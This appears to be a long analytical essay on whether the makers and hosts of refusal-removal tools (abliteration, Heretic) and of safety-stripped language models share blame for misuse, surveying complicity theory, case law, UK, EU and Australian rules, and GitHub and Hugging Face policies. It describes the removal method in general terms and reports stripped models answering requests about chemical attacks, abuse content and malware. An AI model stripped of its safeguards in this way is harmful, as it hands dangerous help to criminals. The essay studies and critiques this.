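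Researchers disagree about whether attackers have sped up as a result. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first listed attack. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The fall is probably exaggerated, because recently disclosed flaws cannot yet have long delays and the sources for the dates define an exploit differently.

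If a model can turn a patch into an attack, a model can probably also turn a paper on refusal removal into working code. Anyone with a good coding assistant that doesn't refuse may now be able to use a publication that only specialists could use in 2024. Publishing a method would then be somewhat more like releasing a tool. It still wouldn't be equivalent to posting a checkpoint, because people who download a checkpoint don't have to do the computing and testing themselves or know that the paper exists.

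## Does the user's own choice reduce the publisher's blame?

Whatever someone publishes, a fraud or an attack happens only if another person decides to commit it. The publisher can therefore argue that they only supplied information or a tool, and that the person who misused it did the wrong. Weidmann made a similar argument when he said that criminals use AI because it is a tool.

The argument that the user's choice reduces the publisher's blame is plausible because the user makes the most important decisions. Someone who runs a scam picks the victims, sends the messages and can stop at any point, and the publisher usually never learns of the scam.

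### When a free choice breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its best-known form in a 1959 book on causation. They wrote that a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by a second person, who exploits the situation without working with the first, is "normally held to relieve the first actor of criminal responsibility". *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal cases, describes how the House of Lords relied on that passage in the case of a drug user who died after injecting himself. The Lords held that the man who supplied the drug had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. A typical scammer who downloads a safety-stripped model fits Hart and Honoré's description even better than an addict does, because the scammer is under no pressure and knows exactly what the model is for.

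Honoré wanted such a limit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, because people would otherwise have no achievements or failures of their own. If everyone who made an outcome possible were equally responsible for it, a student's success in an examination would belong just as much to the parents, the teachers and the doctor. By the same reasoning, the fraudster is responsible for a fraud in a way that an engineer whose code contributed several steps earlier is not.

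Most people seem to share this instinct. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that psychology experiments support Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice. Frosch, Cowley and Johnson-Laird, in *Causes, enablers, and the law*, gave 86 students short stories in which one person, the enabler, made a harm possible and another caused it. In one story, a contractor left a lift shaft unguarded and a second man, who knew this, invited a visitor to step inside. The students rated enablers as less responsible than the people who caused the harm, and gave them shorter prison sentences and smaller fines. When a story left out the enabler, students blamed the other person more, which suggests that some of the blame had been going to the enabler. This last comparison is fairly weak because it is between different groups of students. The contractor was also only careless, whereas people publish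 models on purpose.

Hart and Honoré's principle excuses publishers less than it appears to. Glanville Williams, one of its firmest supporters, wrote that the last free agent bears responsibility "along with his accomplices". So even if the user's choice means the publisher didn't cause the harm, the publisher may still have been an accomplice to it. Legal rulings don't settle the moral question either. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) treat people's moral duties to avoid enabling wrongs as separate from civil liability for injuries.

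The principle has also had critics from the start. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that what mattered was how far the second person's act could be expected, whether or not it was voluntary, and how strongly the first person had pushed them toward it. In the *Wallace* case, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who lived in constant pain until he chose euthanasia under Belgian law. His choice was careful and informed, but the English Court of Appeal still let a jury decide whether she had caused his death. The jury did not convict her of murder. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends the appeal ruling on Feinberg's grounds, because her attack explains his decision almost completely.

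Feinberg's two tests support different conclusions about safety-stripped models. The publisher gives nobody a motive for fraud, so the fraudster's own character explains most of the crime. *Causation in the Law*, a draft encyclopedia entry on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, similarly suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity. But misuse of a popular model is very expectable. It would be surprising if none of its many thousands of downloaders misused it, even though the publisher can't predict which ones will.

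Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, goes further and denies that the free choice matters in itself. Suppose I want an enemy dead. I could ask a friend to kill him, thinking there is a 60% chance that the friend will, or build a killing machine that works 60% of the time. If the enemy dies, I seem equally to blame in both cases, although one depends on another person's free decision. The comparison is convincing for somebody who wants the death. It is less convincing for a publisher who would prefer that nobody got hurt, and in that case it shows only that another person's involvement is no automatic excuse. Bazargan-Forward also accepts that a contributor may act less wrongly if the contribution is less likely to lead to harm. A single download of a stripped model is probably very unlikely to lead to harm, but a publisher is answerable for all of the downloads together.

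The general theory is still unsettled. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, argues that criminal law should separate the question of whether someone caused a result from the question of whether that person is responsible for it. The distinction is also useful here, because much of the dispute about publishers concerns responsibility, even when people argue in terms of causation.

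### What makes someone an accomplice?

Christopher Kutz begins with wrongs that no individual controls. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay on his work, gives the bombing of Dresden as an example. An airman who took part may not have affected how many people died, but he has a moral connection to the bombing that somebody at home in Iowa lacks. Kutz explains this by saying that people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it, however much difference they made. Taking part means intending to contribute to something a group is doing together.

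Under Kutz's principle, most publishers are not to blame for most crimes that users commit. Arditi and colleagues had no common plan with any fraudster, and neither did Weidmann. The self-described National Socialist who sold a safety-stripped chatbot for $14.88 is more likely to share the blame, if he meant it to help his movement's violence. Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to people who knowingly take part in a collective harm, even if they don't intend it. That might cover more publishers, though it seems a stretch to say that someone who posts a file is taking part in whatever a stranger later does with it.

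Kutz's principle may apply more strongly to the people who make removal tools, alter models and repackage them, since they are arguably engaged in a shared project to give everyone access to models that don't refuse. If that project as a whole is wrong, none of them can escape blame by pointing out that one upload among thousands changes nothing. But they aren't to blame under the principle if the project does more good than harm.

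Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues against Kutz that accomplices must make a difference, and that they make it through somebody else. Someone who pays for a murder causes the hired killer to kill, without being a killer himself. We can blame the client and still hold the killer responsible, because the client's wrong is getting a responsible person to commit murder. If Gardner is right, the tool defence wrongly assumes that we must choose between blaming the user and blaming the publisher. The user can be fully responsible for a fraud while the publisher is responsible for having contributed to it.

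Gardner also argues that helpers are complicit only if their help actually contributes to the crime. Lending tools to a burglar counts if the burglar uses them, even if he could have broken in without them. It follows that the publisher of a checkpoint isn't complicit in a crime by someone who downloaded the model but got the answer from an ordinary chatbot instead. Arditi and colleagues also aren't complicit in a crime that relied on one of Hartford's 2023 models, because those models predate their paper.

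Gardner would let people justify what they did before calling them accomplices, but only with reasons they actually acted on. He thinks this is why an arms dealer can't use the excuse that another dealer would have made the sale. So a hobbyist who posts a stripped model for fun can't defend the decision afterwards by citing the needs of counter-terrorism researchers, even if those needs are real.

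### Grading the contribution

Kutz and Gardner mostly explain who counts as an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, try to say how much blame each accomplice deserves. They distinguish accomplices from co-principals, whose own acts are part of the wrong, and from bystanders whose conduct makes no causal contribution at all. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, expresses their view as a formula:

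blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness means how bad the user's wrongdoing is. Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. Contribution is measured mainly by centrality, which is how large and how necessary the help was. It also includes proximity, which is how near the help came to the end of the chain. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's précis of their book, adds how reversible the help was and how often the person gave it. Shared purpose is how far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

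Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly for showing which factors can cancel the others. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but had no choice, so responsibility is zero and the blame is too. A contributor who shares none of the robber's aims can still deserve blame, because the first half of the formula doesn't depend on them. (Taken literally, the second half has an odd result. Sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the measure of purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.)

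The table applies the main factors to a crime committed with a stripped model. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Factor | Authors of a paper | Toolmaker | Publisher of an altered model | Redistributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | Low, since retraining already worked | Moderate if the offender ran the tool | Moderate, though other models would often do | High for people who can't run a full-size model, otherwise low |
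| Proximity | Distant, with several people's choices in between | Fairly distant, unless the offender ran the tool | Close | Usually the closest |
| Reversibility | None | Can stop updating the tool | Can delete the original, but not copies | Can delete one copy among several |
| Knowledge | That misuse is possible | That some misuse is very likely | That this model answers dangerous requests | From detailed to almost none |
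| Shared purpose | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Usually none, occasionally obvious | Usually none |

Redistributors remove no safeguards, but they are more to blame than that suggests, because the offender often runs their copy. How much they know about what they share varies enormously. A student who converts models of every kind may never have looked at a particular file, while someone who finds models by searching for uncensoring terms has chosen exactly what they repackage. Ignorance still doesn't fully excuse the student, since a filter that skips any model with "abliterated" in its name would take a few minutes to write.

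Knowledge can also matter more than the size of the contribution. The forum user who recommended Heretic to a would-be scammer wrote no software and altered no model, but knew that this person meant to commit a crime. Weidmann knew only that some users would be criminals. If the scam went ahead with Heretic's help, the forum user would be considerably more complicit in it than Weidmann.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contains a similar contrast from elsewhere in AI. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses but may not be blameworthy. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals in the wrong. They know the customer and the plan, and they fit their work to that plan. Very few publishers of stripped models do anything comparable, although an operator who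 ran a hosted service for a known criminal group would.

Blame of this kind can also be outweighed. Lepora and Goodin argue that an aid agency may be right to give supplies to a warlord when people would otherwise starve, but should still admit that it is contributing to a wrong. A security researcher who publishes a method to warn developers could likewise defend the decision while admitting that it contributes to later misuse. This seems more honest than claiming to have no connection with that misuse.

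### Intending harm and foreseeing it

People intend what they aim at, whether as an end or as a means, and merely foresee the side effects they expect but don't need. One test is whether the plan would have failed without the harm. If nobody ever committed a crime with Heretic, Weidmann's project would still have achieved everything he said he wanted, so on his account the crimes were foreseen but not intended.

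A publisher's intentions affect how much blame they deserve for what a user chooses to do. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a man who stood to inherit under his victim's will. He spent months secretly drugging the victim and undermining his confidence, then encouraged him to drink whisky in the hope that it would kill him. The victim chose to drink, but the courts still held the man responsible for the death. Hoping for harm is not enough, though. A nephew who recommends a cruise and hopes that the ship will sink has no real plan to kill his uncle. An extremist who posts a stripped model in a channel where people discuss attacks, to help them plan better ones, is much more like the man with the whisky than the nephew. A hobbyist who posts the same file without that aim could deserve far less blame.

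Someone who foresees harm without intending it still bears some responsibility. Kaiserman quotes an English judge's example of someone who sells a gun to a man who wants it for a murder. The seller may not care whether the victim lives, but he has still helped. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* covers the debate over whether people are responsible for consequences they failed to foresee. That debate hardly matters for toolmakers and publishers of altered models, because misuse is so obviously possible. They differ from the gun seller mainly because they don't know which users are dangerous.

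The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, gives conditions under which someone may cause a harm they foresee. The act must not be wrong in itself. The person must intend only the good effect, and the harm must not be the means of achieving it. The good must be important enough to justify the harm, and many versions add that the person must have no less harmful way to achieve it. The standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient strong pain relief, knowing it may shorten the patient's life.

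A publisher who wants to help novelists write violent scenes can meet the conditions about aims and means, since any fraud committed with the model plays no part in helping them. The condition about proportion is much harder to meet. If a selective change like David and Gervais's would satisfy most users, a publisher who removes every refusal creates more risk than the good purpose requires. Arditi and colleagues have a stronger claim to meet this condition, because developers could hardly have protected the refusal signal without knowing what it was.

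### What is refusal removal aimed at?

Young judged refusal removal by how many harmful requests an altered model still refused. Someone interested only in needless refusals would have measured those instead. A maker who treats a low count as success intends the model to answer requests for harmful instructions, but that does not amount to intending that anyone act on the answers.

But for some makers, even the dangerous answers may be a side effect. Abliteration suppresses a general signal for refusing, so a person who uses it to remove silly refusals will also remove sensible ones. Harmful requests are also the obvious way to test whether the signal is gone, whatever the tester's reasons for removing it. And some makers object to the control itself, so they have no reason to preserve any refusals. Weidmann wanted to remove every refusal on principle, including the one about bombs, though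 he presumably didn't want anyone to build a bomb.

So the act usually has a mixed aim, and the technique is little evidence of a particular person's motives. Descriptions and marketing are slightly better evidence. The word "uncensored" presents refusals as a restriction on speech, which fits Weidmann's complaint and doesn't imply a criminal purpose, but a criminal can also learn from it exactly what the file offers. Abliteration.ai markets to people who simulate attacks, which is some evidence of a professional purpose, although its identity checks are too weak for it to be sure who its customers are. A price containing a neo-Nazi code is strong evidence of a worse motive.

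A warning against illegal use is poor evidence of good intentions, because it takes little effort to write and the publisher can't enforce it. The publisher's actions are better evidence. Someone concerned about needless refusals could test for them, keep the refusals about mass-casualty weapons and describe the result accurately. A publisher who boasts that a model will help with malware or poisons is using dangerous answers to attract users, even if the same page tells readers not to act on them.

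### Is a stripped model like a knife?

Defenders of open tools often compare them with knives, cars or computers. Criminals use all of these, but we don't consider a knife maker complicit in a stabbing. Evidence on use gives the comparison some support, since most of the applications that 10a Labs found were not explicitly malicious. People can also use a stripped model, like any other, to summarise documents or write poems.

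Most of the lawful uses a publisher can list for a stripped model were already possible with the original, so the credit for them belongs to the original's developer. For requests the original would have answered, the alteration adds nothing and may make the answers slightly less truthful. All of its benefit and danger come from the requests the original would have refused.

Publishing a model with its refusals removed, or a method for removing them, is more like selling a device that disables a car's alcohol lock than like selling a knife. The same edge of a knife cuts bread and people, so its maker can't remove one use and keep the other. An alcohol lock stops drunk drivers from starting the engine. Disabling it helps them every time, but helps sober drivers only when the lock would have blocked them by mistake. The device's maker could truthfully say that cars have countless lawful uses,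 but most people would want to know how often the lock blocks sober drivers.

The benefit of removing refusals varies by user. For the students who defended computer systems in a competition, removing Llama 3.3's refusals could have helped with at most about one request in fifteen. In Sokhansanj's tests, the modified models complied with most requests for harmful instructions, and ordinary models with almost none. These results come from different models and different kinds of request, so they don't give a ratio of benefit to harm, but they suggest that removing refusals affected much less of these students' ordinary work than of what a criminal could get. A novelist or a professional attack tester might meet many more needless refusals. The tool defence therefore depends partly on how well developers train their models, and it weakens as they reduce needless refusals.

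Heretic works on many models, but its only purpose is to remove refusals. The knife comparison fits a scientific paper better, because Arditi and colleagues' finding also helps explain how models work, and other researchers have used it to build defences. The comparison also fits a stripped model used by someone who has to see dangerous behaviour to study it, such as a counter-terrorism researcher, but probably few of the people who download one have such a job.

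### Blame is not a fixed amount

It is hard to see why a hired killer would deserve less blame because somebody hired him, or why the client would deserve less because the killer was willing. The draft entry on Gardner's website makes a similar point about causes, that the person who pulls the trigger contributes just as much to the death as if nobody had arranged it. The tool defence is still appealing, partly because people tend to think of blame as a fixed amount, so that whatever the user takes is no longer the publisher's. The students in the experiments by Frosch and colleagues seem to have thought this way to some extent.

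The main accounts all hold the fraudster responsible for the fraud, but none treats the fraudster's free choice as enough to clear everyone who helped. Hart and Honoré's principle comes closest, though its supporters treated accomplices as a separate case. The user's choice therefore divides the blame but seldom removes all of the publisher's share. How much it removes depends on the publisher's knowledge, purpose and reasons. The researchers who published the 2024 finding on refusal may bear almost no blame, because their work was far from any crime and useful to defenders. An attacker's choice removes very little blame from someone who supplied the stripped model knowing of the planned attack.

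## How do laws and hosting rules separate describing from supplying?

Courts and legislators have mostly separated describing from supplying by asking what the publisher intended and what the published material does when used. No law in force, and no bill introduced in 2026, appears to deal specifically with removing a language model's refusals or publishing a model without them. The rules that might apply originally addressed other subjects, including a murder manual, DVD decryption and fake nudes.

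### A manual for contract killers

In 1993 James Perry killed a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him. Perry had followed *Hit Man*, a book of detailed instructions for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin. The trial judge ruled for Paladin on free-speech grounds, but in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead.

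Paladin relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects people who advocate crime, unless they are trying to provoke imminent crime and are likely to succeed. The appeals court replied that this rule covers arguments in favour of crime, but that step-by-step instructions can amount to aiding and abetting even if they consist only of words.

To get an early ruling, however, Paladin had agreed that the court could assume it intended would-be killers to use the book. The judges said that a publisher who merely foresees misuse would normally be in a different position, since almost any reporter or textbook writer can foresee some misuse. The parties settled in 1999, so no jury decided what Paladin had intended.

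*Rice* is therefore little help to anyone suing over the 2024 paper on refusal, which was written for other researchers. It would be more useful against an extremist who posted a tutorial to help others plan attacks. Under *Rice*, describing a method is not a complete defence, and a publisher's purpose can matter more than the form of publication.

Congress took a similar approach to weapons in a 1999 law, which makes it a crime to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it in a violent federal crime, or to give it to a particular person knowing that they plan such a crime. Someone who gave a stripped model to a person they knew was plotting a bombing might be guilty of this, but it is unclear whether supplying a model counts as distributing the information it can produce.

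### Code is speech that also does something

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the supply of certain tools separately from their use. Nobody may offer the public a tool that is primarily designed to break access controls on copyrighted works, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed by its supplier for breaking such controls.

Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, tested the ban. In late 1999 his website carried an article about DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, along with copies of the program. Film studios sued, and a judge ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to copies elsewhere, though he could still write about it. A federal appeals court upheld the order in *Universal v. Corley* (2001).

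The judges accepted that code is speech, because programmers can read it and learn from it. But code also makes a computer do something, with little human judgement in between, and the judges held that Congress could regulate that function. They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. Because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any message it carried, they applied a more lenient test than the one American courts use for censorship.

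On this reasoning, Heretic's source code both explains refusal removal and performs it, so a legislature could probably restrict the tool without restricting papers about the method. A checkpoint has a weaker claim to be speech, since people learn little from reading billions of numbers, but American courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects model weights. A law against stripped models would also be harder to defend than the DVD rule in one way, because it would single out models for the answers they give, and a judge might see that as a restriction on content.

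A ban on tools can also discourage people from describing them. In 2001 the recording industry warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that he might face legal action under the Act if he presented a paper on defeating digital watermarks in music. The paper contained no ready-made tool, but Felten's team withdrew it from a conference and went to court. The industry then said it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the work that August, after months of uncertainty.

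The Act is a poor fit for refusal removal because refusal training doesn't control access to the weights, which anyone who strips a model already has. A developer's licence can forbid refusal removal directly. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.3 forbids people to circumvent or remove safety measures, so stripping the model breaks Meta's terms. Many Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify them and has no such condition. Even where a licence forbids refusal removal, only the developer is likely to enforce it, and suing hundreds of hobbyists would be expensive and unpopular.

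### Products with lawful uses

In cases about products rather than instructions, American courts usually protect the supplier if customers have lawful uses for the product. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony could sell video recorders, even though some buyers used them to copy films illegally, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited that protection. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software, and a study for the film and music companies found that about 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. There was also evidence that the two firms intended their software to be used for infringement. Both had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy, neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so heavier use brought in more money. The Court held unanimously that a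 supplier is liable for users' infringement if it distributes a device with the object of promoting that use, as shown by its words or other active steps. Failing to add a filter would not be enough on its own to make a supplier liable.

*Grokster* is a copyright case, and courts would not automatically extend it to fraud or hacking. If they did, Heretic's publicity would be fairly safe, because it promoted removing refusals, which is lawful in itself. A publisher who advertised a model's skill at writing ransomware would be in more danger. (Even then the publisher might say that professional testers were the intended customers, and for some models this would be true.)

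In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers. Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying the trade despite knowing that some dealers were selling to traffickers. The Court held that this was not enough to make them accomplices. A toolmaker who knows only that some unidentified users will commit crimes could make much the same defence.

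### British offences for making and supplying tools

British law goes further in covering people who foresee misuse without wanting it. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending that someone use it to hack or disrupt a computer, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. An article can be a program or any electronic data, which seems broad enough to include model weights. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

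The word "likely" is hard to apply to tools with both legitimate and criminal uses. A penetration tester who publishes attack code may be nearly certain that some stranger will abuse it, but Parliament did not mean to outlaw ordinary security work. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service asks prosecutors to consider whether the article was developed primarily to commit computer offences and whether it has a substantial base of legitimate users. A general stripped model would probably pass this test, but one that its publisher has altered and advertised for breaking into systems might not. The Fraud Act 2006 has a comparable offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for making or supplying articles while knowing that they are designed for fraud or intending them to be used for it.

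The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further for fake nudes. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images. Prosecutors need to show only that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing it for that use, not that the supplier wanted anyone to misuse it. The maximum sentence is three years.

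A supplier can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without the subject's consent. Section 99 of the Act, which creates the offence, also has a defence for work to prevent or investigate crime, and others for the security services and the regulator Ofcom. It has no general defence for academic research, so someone who altered an image model to study the problem would have to show that they took all reasonable steps or that their work was meant to prevent crime.

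The Act defines a "thing" to include programs, services and information in electronic form. A very detailed tutorial might therefore count as a thing that facilitates creating fake nudes, although the word "generator" suggests that Parliament was thinking of working software. A safety-stripped language model is probably outside the offence because it produces text.

Parliament has approved harsher rules for child sexual abuse images, but they had not taken effect by 25 August 2026. Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Suppliers have a defence if they didn't know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it, but taking reasonable steps is not a defence. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* presents AI models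 optimised for making abuse images as the target.

The same part of the Act also extends the existing ban on possessing a "paedophile manual" to advice on creating abuse images. In Scotland, the maximum sentence is three years, and people with a legitimate reason to have the material have a defence. Parliament would therefore punish instructions as well as tools in this area, but with a lower maximum for possessing the instructions. The extension had not taken effect by late August either.

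### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that trained it. Someone who modifies the model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission suggested a rough indicator of such a change, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

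Refusal removal falls far below that threshold. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Meta trained Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.8 × 10²³. Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 and used one GPU. If they ran it for 100 hours at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is close to the chip's maximum, they used about 10²⁰ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. Abliteration needs even fewer operations and arguably involves no training.

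The indicator probably excludes every hobbyist who strips a model, but it doesn't fully settle the question. The Commission called it indicative, the guidelines don't bind courts, and the underlying test includes systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals from one of the most capable open models changes its risk significantly, even though doing so takes very little computing. That argument would be much weaker for a small model on a laptop.

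Becoming a provider would not make publication illegal either. A person who modifies an ordinary model would mainly have to document the change and any new training data, and the Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source releases. The heavier duties, such as assessing and reducing risk, apply only to models with systemic risk.

The EU has been more direct about images. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a mid-2026 study by the non-profit AI Forensics, which said the EU was moving towards a ban on nudification apps. Brandstätter (2026) reports that in July the European Commission was examining the group's findings about Hugging Face and pointed to the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content, and to parts of the AI Act that took effect on 2 August. These rules give the Commission ways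 to pressure a host, but a safety-stripped language model is not obviously illegal content.

### Australia's rule for hosts

Australian law probably comes closest to covering stripped language models. Julie Inman Grant, head of the online safety regulator eSafety, issued the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* in June 2024, and it took effect six months later. It has a category for sites that let people upload machine-learning models. These sites must have terms requiring uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their models will generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. A site that learns of a breach must enforce this requirement, and in any proceedings it must produce evidence of what it did.

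Both kinds of material can be text. Child sexual exploitation material includes written descriptions, and pro-terror material includes direct or indirect instruction in a terrorist act. A stripped language model can produce at least some of this text. In the tests that The Irish Times reported, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse and answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space.

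Someone who removes every refusal has taken away one of the main safeguards against those outputs, so it is hard to see how they have minimised the risk. Someone who removed only needless refusals and kept those on child abuse and terrorism could comply much more easily. The standard doesn't mention refusal removal, but on a natural reading it treats selective removal differently from complete removal. It also treats models differently from methods, since the uploading rule doesn't apply to a paper or a tutorial. Whether a response is "appropriate" depends partly on proportionality and on the service's scale and reach, so an obscure upload might not require the same response as a popular one.

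The standard has already affected Hugging Face. In November 2025, eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms for all account holders after the regulator raised concerns. eSafety said failure to act on breaches could lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million. It also said Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to create exploitation material, including depictions of real children. Its examples were about images, and it did not mention any action over a safety-stripped language model.

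The table gives rough judgements about how these rules would apply to a publisher with no criminal purpose.

| Rule | Paper on the method | Automated tool | Stripped language model | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rice*, on aiding crime through instructions | Very unlikely to apply | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, but binding only on federal courts in one region |
| US ban on circumvention tools | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
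| *Grokster*, on promoting unlawful use | No | Unlikely | Depends on marketing, and only if courts extend it beyond copyright | Yes, for copyright |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible if the publisher expects hacking | Yes |
| UK offence on fake-nude generators | Unlikely | Not if it works only on text models | Probably not | Since 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators | Unlikely | Not if it works only on text models | Probably not | Not by 25 August 2026 |
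| EU duties for model providers | No | No | Probably not, because the change needs so little computing | Yes |
| Australian standard for model-sharing sites | No | No | Probably, through the site's terms | Yes |

### GitHub allows code that people could misuse

In practice, hosting sites decide most cases because they can remove a file without proving anything in court. GitHub's approach comes from computer security. In March 2021 it took down a researcher's demonstration of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software while attackers were exploiting them. Security researchers objected, and some were suspicious because Microsoft owns GitHub. Three months later, GitHub explicitly permitted dual-use security code and said it would assume that people who post it have good intentions (*Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021).

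GitHub bans direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as using the site to deliver malware or control hijacked computers. If people abuse a piece of dual-use code very widely, GitHub may restrict that copy, usually by requiring visitors to log in to see it. It says these restrictions are temporary where feasible and aren't meant to permanently remove the code or its copies from the site.

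GitHub drew the same distinction when the Financial Times asked about Heretic. According to The Irish Times, GitHub said it prohibits content that directly supports active attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value. Heretic is easier to allow under this policy than malware is, because running it doesn't attack anyone's computer.

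GitHub doesn't apply this reasoning to everything it owns. It regards npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, as a place for installing and running code, not for research. The same dangerous code might therefore be allowed on a GitHub page where people read it but not on npm, where one command installs it. This is very close to the distinction between a method and a tool, but the company bases it on what people use each site for, and GitHub itself still allows one-command tools like Heretic.

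The rules for generative AI depend more on a project's purpose. GitHub bans projects designed for, or encouraging, the use of AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It looks at how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation and links contain, and what support its maintainers give. A judge applying *Grokster* would look for similar evidence.

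Malware is not on that list. 10a Labs found one GitHub account still hosting two hacking assistants built on an uncensored model, one of them advertised as an "Advanced Malware Generator". Under GitHub's rules, a program like this might count as research until someone uses the site to support an attack. It's also possible that nobody had reported it.

### Hugging Face removed one model and left similar ones

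Hugging Face also judges content largely by its purpose. Its policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Read literally, the second ban could cover a model that will write malware on request, but it could also cover many ordinary models. The policy doesn't appear to ban abliterated models as such.

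In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, confirmed in November that the model was gone. The label mattered because Anthropic had found in September that the base model could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

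The same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of a more recent model. Other accounts also advertised models for offensive security. The makers of one said they had tested it on generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

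From the outside, the name seems to have made the difference, though somebody may have complained about only one model, or the company may have had evidence of misuse that it didn't want to discuss. If the name was the reason, a maker can keep a model online by describing it more discreetly, which does little to reduce what a criminal can do with it. Rules about marketing still have some value, because a discreet name makes the model harder for a novice to find, and a court may treat advertising as evidence of intent.

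The term that eSafety obtained applies however a model is marketed. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes it from an August 2026 copy. Before uploading anything, a user must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site was hosting more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", which seem to conflict with this wording. Either Hugging Face interprets "appropriate steps" very loosely or it isn't enforcing the term against language models.

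Hugging Face's record on sexual images makes weak enforcement the more likely explanation, because its ban there is explicit. The company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value of its moderation. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that one user was nevertheless hosting more than a dozen add-on files for making fake nudes of political figures. Hugging Face had removed some similar files after investigations the year before, but most of the accounts responsible still appeared to be open.

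The British offence on fake-nude generators took effect four days after that report. It exempts a host that didn't know what a user had stored, provided it promptly removes the file or blocks access after finding out. Hugging Face would have trouble claiming it didn't know about the files Transformer found, because Transformer had sent it the list of links. It is less certain whether a British prosecutor could act against a foreign host.

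Hugging Face also lets people run models on its own servers through a feature called Spaces, where it has as much control as any hosted service does. AI Forensics gave nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked them to undress her, and seven did. According to Engadget, only 3% of the audited Spaces moderated their output at all. Hugging Face can't recall a downloaded file, but it could check or shut down a model running on its own servers, so the lack of moderation there is harder to excuse.

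### What a takedown achieves

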